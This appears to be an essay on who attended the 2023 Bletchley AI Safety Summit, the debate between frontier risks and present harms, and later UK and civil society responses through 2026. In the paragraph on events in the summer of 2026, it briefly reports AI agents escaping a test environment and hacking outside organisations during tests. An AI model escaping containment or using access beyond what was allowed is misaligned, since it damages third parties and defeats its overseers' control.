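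Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that the companies' accounts of their safety policies were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She said people from non-governmental organisations, research institutes and governments had replied that the companies' efforts were not good enough. She also wanted trade unions, workers, "ordinary people" and more of the Global South at later summits. Her account suggests that civil society guests could challenge companies directly on the first day, and that at least one government agreed with the groups outside the summit about who was missing.

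### A smaller meeting on the second day

The second day had a separate invitation list, which Clifford explained to MPs a week later in evidence published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Donelan chaired one track, to which ministers from all 28 countries, including China, were invited. Sunak chaired the other, for what Clifford called "like-minded countries only".

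The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) described the plan for Sunak's track. A small group of governments and international bodies would first discuss priorities for the next five years. Companies, academics and civil society would then join to discuss action over the coming year, including government testing of AI models before release. Nine AI developers attended. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the organisers added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. All nine agreed to the testing plan, which was not legally binding.

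The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, counted three civil society representatives in the session that produced the summit's main agreement with industry. One was its executive director, Amba Kak. It did not name the other two or say whether it had counted academics. The government's list does not separate the two days, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If the count is right, companies outnumbered civil society there by three to one. Across the whole summit, academia and civil society had slightly more entries on the list than industry.

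In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned the leaders and executives that they risked further entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors". She argued that a few companies had accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital because regulators had acted too late. She said the summit's assumption that larger systems would be more capable favoured the same companies, since they controlled the chips, cloud services and data these systems need. She described herself as one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". She thought many perspectives were useful, but that people who represented public interests should lead the discussion. She hoped the later summits in Korea and France would invite a broader range of people.

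She also responded to the testing agreement Sunak had just announced. She welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called a voluntary agreement fragile until lawmakers put it into national regulation. She wanted enforceable consequences for any harms the tests revealed, and she asked what would happen to the AI systems already in public use. She made these detailed objections directly to the people who had reached the agreement. Few of the groups at the October roundtables had that access, and a larger civil society presence would have let more of them press the same points.

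According to the UK government, ministers also discussed civil society on the second day, in a session chaired by Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, and supported an approach "bringing in academia and civil society". Clifford told MPs that the ministerial discussions took place "at country-only level". If that includes Dowden's session, no civil society groups took part in it.

### The open letter and the attendees' communique

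Critics of the summit complained, often in the same sentence, that the government had left out people with a stake in AI policy and that it had chosen the wrong subject by putting frontier risks ahead of other harms. These complaints need different remedies. A government could invite unions to a meeting about loss of control over AI and still face the complaint about subject matter, or invite only companies to a meeting about biased hiring software and still face the complaint about exclusion.

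The TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, coordinated an open letter to Sunak dated 30 October. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They called it a "closed door event" and wanted affected communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not say how many places that would require or who should fill them.

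The coordinators' publicity described the signatories in one place as more than 100 civil society organisations and in another as more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners", a total that includes individuals. The signatories were varied. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch among the rights groups. The British unions included Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists. The main American and European union federations also signed, as did the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million members in 167 countries and territories. No one has reported that those members voted on the letter, but they can at least hold their leaders to account.

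Two former government advisers also signed. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, an official advisory body. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit. The government had disbanded that board in September 2023.

Mozilla and AI Now signed the letter although they were on the guest list, so not every signatory was complaining about its own exclusion. Parts of the campaign also overstated the problem. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said the government had excluded people experiencing harm and "other critical expert and activist voices", and Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people shaping AI. But AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which are among the industry's best-known critics, both had places. The letter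 was accurate about workers, because the government had invited no organisation that existed to represent them, even though it expected AI to change how people work.

Other critics focused on who was invited. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 wrote in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that "a very few selected representatives from civil society" were taking part and that the guest list was "far from inclusive". Some objections came from business. Tech Monitor quoted Ryan Carrier, head of the AI standards group ForHumanity, warning of a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". The investor Ekaterina Almasque thought leaving out prominent start-ups would deprive the discussion of critical input.

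On the first day of the summit, some of the guests made a similar complaint. Seven organisations and five individuals signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group. Much of it called for enforceable regulation of existing AI systems and for research independent of industry. The signatories also wrote that the government had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, so their own views were "the perspectives of a limited few". They asked in particular for more people from outside the Global North.

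All five rights and accountability groups in the table had a signatory, if Raji counts for Mozilla (she gave both Berkeley and Mozilla as her affiliations). Schaake, who had chaired a roundtable, also signed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, signed as well, so the complaint about exclusion had some support from both sides of the argument over subject matter. Most of the other organisations listed under academia and civil society did not sign. They may have disagreed or not been asked.

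The communique strengthened the open letter's case, because the communique's signatories had seats at the summit and still thought the selection too narrow. One of them, Chinasa Okolo, later co-wrote *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), which notes criticism that India's AI summit physically excluded civil society.

### The organisers' defence

Clifford had explained the short guest list at the start of October, in a series of posts on X. About 100 people would attend, divided roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and "representatives of international civil society". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, he said that Bletchley Park was small and that the government wanted a tightly focused meeting, far smaller than the UN climate conferences. This meant "very tough decisions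 about invitations".

Clifford also defended the choice of companies. He said that because the summit was about frontier risk, the companies present should be those building the most powerful models. He denied that this would let large companies "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller competitors. He argued that developers of potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, and that companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

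The UK government also answered that it had consulted people elsewhere. In its summary of the pre-summit engagement, it took pride in "our inclusive and comprehensive approach to stakeholder engagement". After the summit, it claimed "an unprecedented range of attendees" in a written statement published by the UK Parliament.

On 8 November, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official for digital technologies, about the summit. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, suggested that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that the reporting before the summit had been "slightly overdone". He thought journalists had "massively oversold" the contrast between civil society groups concerned with present risks and technical organisations and companies concerned with existential ones. He said it had been "really important"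 to have civil society at the summit, and that the published list did not favour groups interested in only one category of risk.

The list supports Mian on that point. It was fairly evenly divided, with five rights and accountability groups and six groups focused on catastrophic risk, and the academic entries probably included people of both kinds. But the unions had asked for workers to be represented, and a balance between two sets of specialists did not meet that request. Mian told the committee that the government had made a judgement about which civil society organisations and universities "should be part of this conversation", and said its aim was to bring in expertise. Neither he nor Clifford explained how they had chosen among civil society groups.

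The limit on numbers was a real constraint. Clifford told the committee he had joined the department only ten weeks before, and there were reasons to keep the meeting small when it was meant to bring the United States and China into the same discussion. But the limit does not explain how the organisers chose who attended. The 40 industry entries included Sony, Salesforce, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and the defence company Helsing, none of which was among the nine developers at the second day's testing session. The organisers had evidently interpreted their own rule about companies broadly, and they could have given one of these places to a union without making the meeting larger.

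The organisers' defence of the agenda also made it harder to justify excluding groups on the grounds that the summit had a narrow purpose. Clifford told MPs that bias was a safety risk and that reports of its exclusion from the summit were wrong. Officials had opened one roundtable by showing a language model giving less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. If the summit covered such problems, organisations representing working-class people had relevant knowledge to offer. A stricter focus on biological weapons and cyber attacks would have given the government a better reason to leave them out.

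Clifford also rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He said the agreement placed demands on very large companies and did not require small firms to submit models for testing. That is a fair reply to the fear that large companies would use safety rules against smaller rivals. Kak's concern was broader, since companies can also gain by becoming the main source of expertise that governments depend on.

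At the end of the session, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked why the government had abolished the advisory board that Lawrence had led. Mian said that the members' terms had ended and that the department would keep drawing on a wide range of expertise. Clark replied that when appointments end, "it is normal to replace them". The exchange weakened the claim that the government was engaging widely elsewhere, because it had closed a standing source of outside advice two months before the summit.

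Ciaran Martin, a summit guest and former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the most balanced defence in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He acknowledged that, in part, the right people had obviously not attended on the first day. He wrote that AI required a far bigger discussion than one among "just over one hundred people", and that countries such as Nigeria and Brazil would want a greater say. But he found a wide range of expert views and a better gender balance than at most technology events. He also argued that without Bletchley there would have been no such meeting. This last argument supports holding the summit, but the critics had mostly asked for a different guest list, not for the summit to be cancelled.

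### The AI Fringe

People without an invitation to the summit could attend the AI Fringe, which was deliberately open to the public and ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023 in London and elsewhere in the UK. Its organisers wanted to bring together industry, civil society and academia, give a platform to communities that such discussions had often left out, and help people understand AI. The discussions covered far more than frontier safety.

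The three groups behind the open letter all spoke at the AI and Society Forum, an unconference (a meeting whose participants set much of the agenda) held on 31 October. *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) describes a workshop there at which Connected by Data invited participants to write their own agenda for Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports that in another session Mary Towers, a TUC policy officer, explained how employers already used AI to recruit, direct and assess staff. She said workers could find AI-assisted decisions difficult to challenge, and proposed that unions and employers negotiate collective agreements on how companies use AI. A union could have given this kind of evidence at the roundtable on AI and society without access to confidential information about frontier models.

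Three organisations on the summit's guest list, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Responsible AI UK and the AI company Faculty, also helped to edit the Fringe's final paper, together with Connected by Data and the advisory firm Milltown Partners. These three could have carried arguments from one event to the other, but the Fringe had no formal route into the summit and began only two days before the ministers met. The Fringe's organisers had also commissioned a citizens' jury, the People's Panel on AI, to follow the events and make recommendations.

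The editors published the paper when the government responded to its White Paper consultation. The civil society section drew on the views of six organisations. Its contributors complained of "an absence of public and civil society voices in AI policy decision-making" and asked for public participation in DSIT's policymaking, the government's monitoring of future AI risks and the AI Safety Institute. That would have given civil society a part in the routine work of government as well as places at a two-day summit.

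## Should AI safety policy start with frontier risks or present harms?

Inviting more groups to Bletchley Park would not have settled what the summit should discuss. Many critics wanted governments to deal first with harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, unfair dismissal by algorithm and intrusive surveillance. The UK government and groups that study catastrophic risk thought the most advanced models needed separate, urgent attention. The two sides disagree mostly about which problems should get meetings, staff and laws first.

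### The case for frontier risks

The UK government gave two main reasons in 2023 for limiting the summit to misuse and loss of control. The first was that companies might soon release models "many times more powerful" than existing ones. Even the developers found it hard to predict what such models could do, and people who wanted to cause harm might get access to them. The second was that no country could manage these risks alone, so the government wanted an international discussion to begin quickly.

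The UK government also wanted to avoid duplicating other work. It pointed out that the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process were already working on other risks from AI, and it cited the White Paper as an example of domestic work.

Other supporters of a frontier agenda stressed the scale of what could go wrong. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, asking the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to human-level AI leading to outcomes such as extinction. Even a chance that small would justify a lot of prevention,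 since no court or regulator could undo the harm afterwards. But the figure is a guess about a technology that did not yet exist, and nobody can check it the way an auditor can check wrongful benefit decisions.

The argument about duplication works only if the other processes produce results. In February 2024 Donelan told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government was not "lurching towards legislation", partly because a law might be out of date by the time it passed. She instead offered existing regulators £10 million, some of it for skills (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). The government could reasonably leave bias to another forum, but people harmed by biased systems then had reason to ask what that forum had achieved.

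### The case for present harms

The civil society guests who signed the communique at the summit cited a decade of research on discrimination, privacy lapses, weak competition and harmful information. Their examples, published by CDT, included software that affects workers' pay and autonomy, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in schools and at borders. They thought governments already knew enough to require transparency and testing, and should not wait for research on more advanced systems.

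They also argued that acting on these harms would lay the groundwork for dealing with later ones. They wanted laws that required independent testing at every stage, made companies liable when things went wrong, and let injured people seek redress and regulators impose penalties. Without such institutions, they wrote, society would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow". They added that researchers cannot judge safety in a laboratory alone, and must also look at where an organisation uses a system and ask whether it should be using AI for that task at all.

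The groundwork argument is stronger for some of these powers than for others. A regulator that can demand documents from a developer or order an independent test can use the same power on a biased hiring tool and on a model that helps hackers. Redress is less useful against the worst frontier risks because it compensates people after the harm. Expertise doesn't always carry over. Someone who can audit a benefits system may not know how to test whether a model would help a person make a pathogen, and a laboratory that runs such tests can do little for a worker fired by software. Governments can therefore use the same legal powers for both kinds of problem, but they need separate specialists for each.

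### Does talk of catastrophe distract the public?

Some critics say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a later paper on how to assess such risks. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argues that AI companies stir up fears of extinction to avoid discussing harms such as the ecological damage from data centres.

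In November 2026, Daily Maverick's *Forget future existential threats* (2026) repeated Gebru's point and added violence against women to her list. The article cited an Oxford Internet Institute study that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes. Of the models the researchers analysed, 96% targeted identifiable women.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts the public. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific and balanced for gender and ideology. They assigned participants to read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that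 they would read consistently.

Participants then rated various outcomes. The main measures were how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group.

| Study | Date | Participants | Effect on ratings of immediate risks |
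|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability rose by 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the UK and 1,500 in the US | Impact fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a borderline result; likelihood rose by 0.36, not significant after adjustment |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No significant change after adjustment |

The adjustment matters because the researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in Studies 1 and 3. But in Study 3, which gives the clearest comparison, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of risk about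 equally.

These results count against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but they are less decisive than the paper's title suggests. Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. The fall in Study 2 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Study 3 did not reproduce it, but only Study 2 had British participants, so the results are least certain for the UK, which held the summit. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than months of news coverage.

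The most important limit of the experiments is that they measured public concern. A participant can give every risk a high score, but a minister who spends an hour on biological weapons cannot spend that hour on hiring software. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, overstates the result by treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

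Even people who fear a catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and reported that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They thought messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they have an interest in which messages work.

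### Budgets and ministers' time

There is much less evidence on whether frontier risks displace other work inside government. At the February 2024 hearing, the Lords committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, said her committee had found "too narrow a focus on the high end of safety issues" within government. It wanted ministers to prioritise near-term risks. She also thought official attention had moved during 2023 from AI's opportunities to its dangers. Her remarks only partly support the critics, because her main complaint was that the government was neglecting the opportunities.

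Donelan denied that priorities had changed. She blamed the media for the emphasis on catastrophe and said ministers managed risks so that people could enjoy AI's benefits. She thought one of the biggest risks was that people would become too scared to use AI.

If something was crowding out work on discrimination, the promotion of AI may have contributed as much as the fear of it, judging by the sums discussed at the hearing. The White Paper had promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the forerunner of AISI, which was ten times what Donelan was now offering regulators. The comparison is rough, since the taskforce was also meant to build up British AI capability and regulators have their own budgets. Both amounts are small beside the more than £1.5 billion that Donelan said the government had invested in computing power.

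To prove displacement, a researcher would need to know what officials would otherwise have done with the same time and money, and none of these figures can establish that. Governments can also work on several risks at once. Turner reported in *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks* that ministers opened a call for evidence on safety rules for toys that contain AI just as the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was preparing to call AI the biggest security challenge of the decade. But a speech and a call for evidence take few resources, and work on different risks competes more for specialist staff and time in Parliament.

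### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The government chose between harms more openly in February 2025, when it renamed AISI and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. AISI gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the official statement that the institute would concentrate on understanding the "most serious risks".

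Loss of control stayed within AISI's remit. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that dangers might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The remit also still covered some present harms, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The government kept the harms that police and security services deal with and dropped those that mainly concern equality and civil liberties groups, so it had not simply preferred future risks to present ones.

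Kyle linked the change to economic growth as well as security. According to Fortune (2025), he called it the "logical next step" in an approach that would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". At the same time, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI and growth, although Anthropic is one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the government's statement in October 2023 that the new body would study social harms such as bias. Kyle's assurance that the work would not change could still be accurate if AISI had done little on bias. The government would then have abandoned its promise to study bias without ending much existing work.

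Ministers had a reasonable case for specialising. Few public bodies can test whether an unreleased model would help with weapons, while existing regulators can investigate discrimination. But the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that nobody had said who would take over the rest, and the government's 2023 argument about other forums had the same weakness. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. It argued that these models have security flaws, so using them there could itself threaten national security.

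AISI's specialist work also depends on decisions made abroad. The Trump administration did not lift a block on American companies giving AISI early access to their models until October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

### Common ground between the two camps

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an extreme-risk group, had already endorsed the groundwork argument in 2023 by signing the communique. Campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, later took up some of the critics' concerns. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* describes a statement that warned of economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties as well as human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it. A 2025 call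 for international limits on AI covered engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

In March 2026, unions and catastrophic-risk groups both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Pause AI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, also signed.

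Events that summer made loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that such incidents mainly reflected engineering failures and did not show an existential risk. Even so, a containment failure that damages another organisation's systems is a present harm, and possibly a sign of more serious harms to come.

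In September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, responded in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people should distrust the executives but believe them about the danger. She asked for strict regulation to hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and to prevent more. On the same day, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and developers that the race for more powerful AI was increasing "existential risks to every aspect of our lives". He wanted them to base controls on human rights law, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*.

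### The September 2026 call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and individuals called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They included Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, and other members of IFEX, an international network that defends free expression. The signatories said they work on digital and labour rights, gender and racial justice, education, the environment and civil liberties.

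The full statement appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories noted expert warnings of an existential threat to humanity, but wrote that "the harms are already here". They listed mass fraud, surveillance, weapons systems, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs, and the concentration of power and wealth. They asked governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to start negotiating a binding treaty. They told companies to halt work on these models and investors to pause their funding.

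The signatories set five conditions for ending the moratorium:

- independent certification of models against international safety and human rights standards, with effective means of containment and shutdown
- disclosure of serious incidents, failed tests and spending on safety
- a duty on companies to prevent human rights and environmental harms, backed by civil and criminal liability
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some forms of AI that improves itself
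- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

Certification of this kind would put the groundwork argument into practice, because one regulator could check a model for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. But with these conditions, the signatories were demanding much more than a pause for safety testing. Even a government that had solved containment would have to keep the moratorium until companies met their environmental duties. The moratorium would also be difficult to apply, because the signatories defined frontier AI by its potential to cause severe or widespread harm, whereas the UK government had defined it by capability. Under the signatories' definition, regulators would have to assess a model's dangers before they knew whether the moratorium applied to it.

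The statement shows that rights groups were willing to campaign against frontier development itself, which the 2023 communique had not asked governments to stop. It does not prove that particular organisations had changed their minds, since different groups may have signed each text. But the language had changed. On 30 September the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

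Later in 2026 four American advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the children's safety group Heat Initiative, made a similar argument in court. They asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a fifth company from developing and releasing new models. Their complaint relied on loss-of-control incidents and the companies' own warnings. Heat Initiative's chief executive, Brooke Istook, also spoke of chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide and tools that turned ordinary photographs into sexual abuse material, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. A freeze on new models would leave those chatbots and image tools in use, so regulators would still need to act against existing products to protect children.

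## Whose perspectives should shape frontier AI policy?

Officials and campaigners on all sides say they want diverse views on frontier AI, but they mean several things by "diverse". The case for inviting many people to a roundtable, or only a few, depends on which meaning they intend.

### Five kinds of diversity

Members of a group can differ in expertise, exposure to harm, country, demographic characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and disability, and their view of the risks. A group that is varied in one of these ways may not be varied in the others. For example, six machine learning researchers from six countries may have read the same papers and worry about the same failures. A warehouse worker, a care worker and a benefits claimant from the same English town may never have trained a model, but between them they could know a lot about software that sets shifts and stops payments.

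The UK's meetings in 2023 could truthfully be called diverse, but only in some respects. The techUK event covered many kinds of expertise, but nearly everyone came from business. The civil society guests at Bletchley held different views of the risks, though few came from outside Europe and North America.

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, has done much to popularise the idea that diverse groups solve problems better. In a passage quoted in *Review Scott E Page The Difference* (2007), he recommends seeking out people whose experiences, training and identities "translate into diverse perspectives and heuristics". On this view, a mix of identities helps solve a problem only if people think about it differently. A government might still want a demographic mix for fairness, even if everyone reasoned alike.

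Organisations that recommend participation usually give several reasons for it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 bodies, including the OECD, the UN and civil society groups. It found five expected benefits of involving outsiders when companies build AI: a better balance of power, a better grasp of the context in which people use a system, earlier warning of risks, more understanding and trust, and public scrutiny. Its survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten found that companies mostly involved outsiders for commercial reasons such as customer value and legal compliance. The study concerns product development. Campaigners make similar claims about government policy, but those claims need different evidence.

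### Should the people affected have a say?

The moral argument for including a wide range of views is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies of Connected by Data apply this principle to AI in workplaces and communities, where they want decisions to include "all of us, not just the privileged few".

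The principle is easiest to apply to a decision with clear boundaries. If a hospital plans to let software choose which patients a nurse sees first, the patients and nurses are easy to identify. Frontier AI has no such boundaries, because if a model could help someone start an epidemic, everyone alive has a stake. The principle alone then gives no reason to invite a union before a bank.

A government can limit whom it consults by giving priority to people who could lose most and have the fewest other ways to be heard. By that test, workers whose employers may replace them with AI have a stronger claim to be consulted than a software company with a public affairs office. But people who might gain from AI are affected too. Someone with an untreatable disease could reasonably want AI research to go faster, so affected people will not always ask for tighter rules.

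Ministers can reply that voters already have a say because they elect the government. This fairly answers the charge that a decision has no democratic basis, though voters in a general election choose between whole programmes, not between positions on model testing. The reply does not work for people abroad, such as someone in Lagos who has no vote in Britain but could be affected by a British decision about which models to test.

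Being affected by a decision also doesn't make someone an expert on every question it raises. If an algorithm wrongly refuses a woman a benefit, she can explain how long her appeal took and what she went without in the meantime, but she may know no more than anyone else about whether next year's models will resist being shut down. The moral argument therefore gives affected people a strong claim to be heard on which risks are acceptable and how to put things right, and a weaker claim on technical forecasts.

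### Do varied groups notice what specialists miss?

The practical argument for breadth is that a varied group makes fewer mistakes. Its best-known mathematical support is the diversity prediction theorem, which Page summarises as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". In full:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

Here θ is the true value, sᵢ is person i's estimate, and c is the average of the estimates. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates, which measures how far apart they are.

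Suppose three advisers estimate how many of 100 companies will use AI to screen job applicants next year. They say 10, 20 and 60, an average of 30. The true number turns out to be 25.

| Estimate | Squared distance from the truth (25) | Squared distance from the group's average (30) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 225 | 400 |
| 20 | 25 | 100 |
| 60 | 1,225 | 900 |
| Average | 491.7 | 466.7 |

The group is off by 5, so its squared error is 25, which equals 491.7 − 466.7. This relationship holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the sum of two differences, one between the person's estimate and the group's average and the other between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum produces an extra term that multiplies the two differences together. These terms cancel across the group because deviations from an average add up to zero.

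*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) draws the practical lesson that using the group's average answer is better, on average, than picking one person's answer at random. The theorem guarantees no more than that. In the example, the adviser who said 20 was also off by 5, so a minister who could have identified her in advance would have gained nothing by consulting the other two.

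More disagreement doesn't always help, however. If the third adviser had said 90 instead of 60, the variance would have risen from 466.7 to 1,266.7. But the average individual error would have risen by more, from 491.7 to 1,491.7, so the group's squared error would have grown from 25 to 225. The estimate of 60 helped because the other two were too low and it raised the average by about the right amount. A new participant improves a group's estimate when her mistakes offset other people's, and an outlandish opinion can easily make it worse.

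The theorem also requires a quantity with a true value, such as the number of companies that use a hiring tool or, in principle, the probability that a model can help someone make a pathogen. If a union wants to ban dismissal by algorithm and an employers' group wants no restriction, a rule halfway between them may be a sensible compromise, but it is no closer to the truth, because they disagree about what matters rather than about a measurement. Much of the argument between supporters of a frontier agenda and critics of present harms is also about what matters. Besides, roundtable guests rarely give numerical estimates, and officials do not average what they hear.

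Lu Hong and Page also proved a result about problem-solving, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates it with a small example. There are four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, each better than the one before. One solver can only improve a to b and c to d. Another can only improve b to c. If they start from a, any number of copies of the first solver will stop at b, even though that solver is better on average. The two solvers working in turn will reach d.

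Romaniega argues that the theorem's assumptions largely build in its conclusion. Under those assumptions, no solver ever makes a solution worse, and there is always someone in the pool who can improve an imperfect one. He thinks the result depends on having someone who can make progress where others are stuck, which is itself a kind of ability. Under assumptions he considers more realistic, he finds that ability outweighs diversity, though he still calls diversity one important factor among others.

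For AI policy, the most doubtful assumption is that all the solvers rank possible solutions in the same order. A union and an employer may know different things and still be unable to improve on each other's proposals, because each regards the other's improvement as a loss. The mathematics therefore supports a limited version of the practical argument, which is that officials should look for people who know something the specialists don't and are likely to make different mistakes. An adviser who helps people appeal against automated benefit decisions may fit that description better than another research institute that works from the same published studies.

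### Do outside voices prevent regulatory capture?

Campaigners for wider participation also say that outside groups can stop companies from shaping policy to their own advantage. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest caused by industry influence. By this definition, lobbying alone is not capture, and neither is a bad policy that officials devised without industry influence.

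Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, people named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence, by steering attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and the management of information, such as withholding details of how a company trained its model, in 9.

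The interviewees mostly feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the charge Matt Clifford had rejected before and after the Bletchley summit. An expert at a UK think tank described a subtler danger, that a technical framing turns a political question that concerns many groups into a "technocratic discipline". A narrow summit agenda could have that effect even if no company asked for it.

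Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that companies have already captured American AI policy, and most of their interviewees did not think they had. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews recorded what informed people believed. Even so, the recommendations follow sensibly from the interviews. The researchers want governments to build their own technical expertise and give civil society more access, especially before anyone drafts a proposal. A policy executive at a European think tank told them that this early stage may matter most because it determines the shape of the eventual law.

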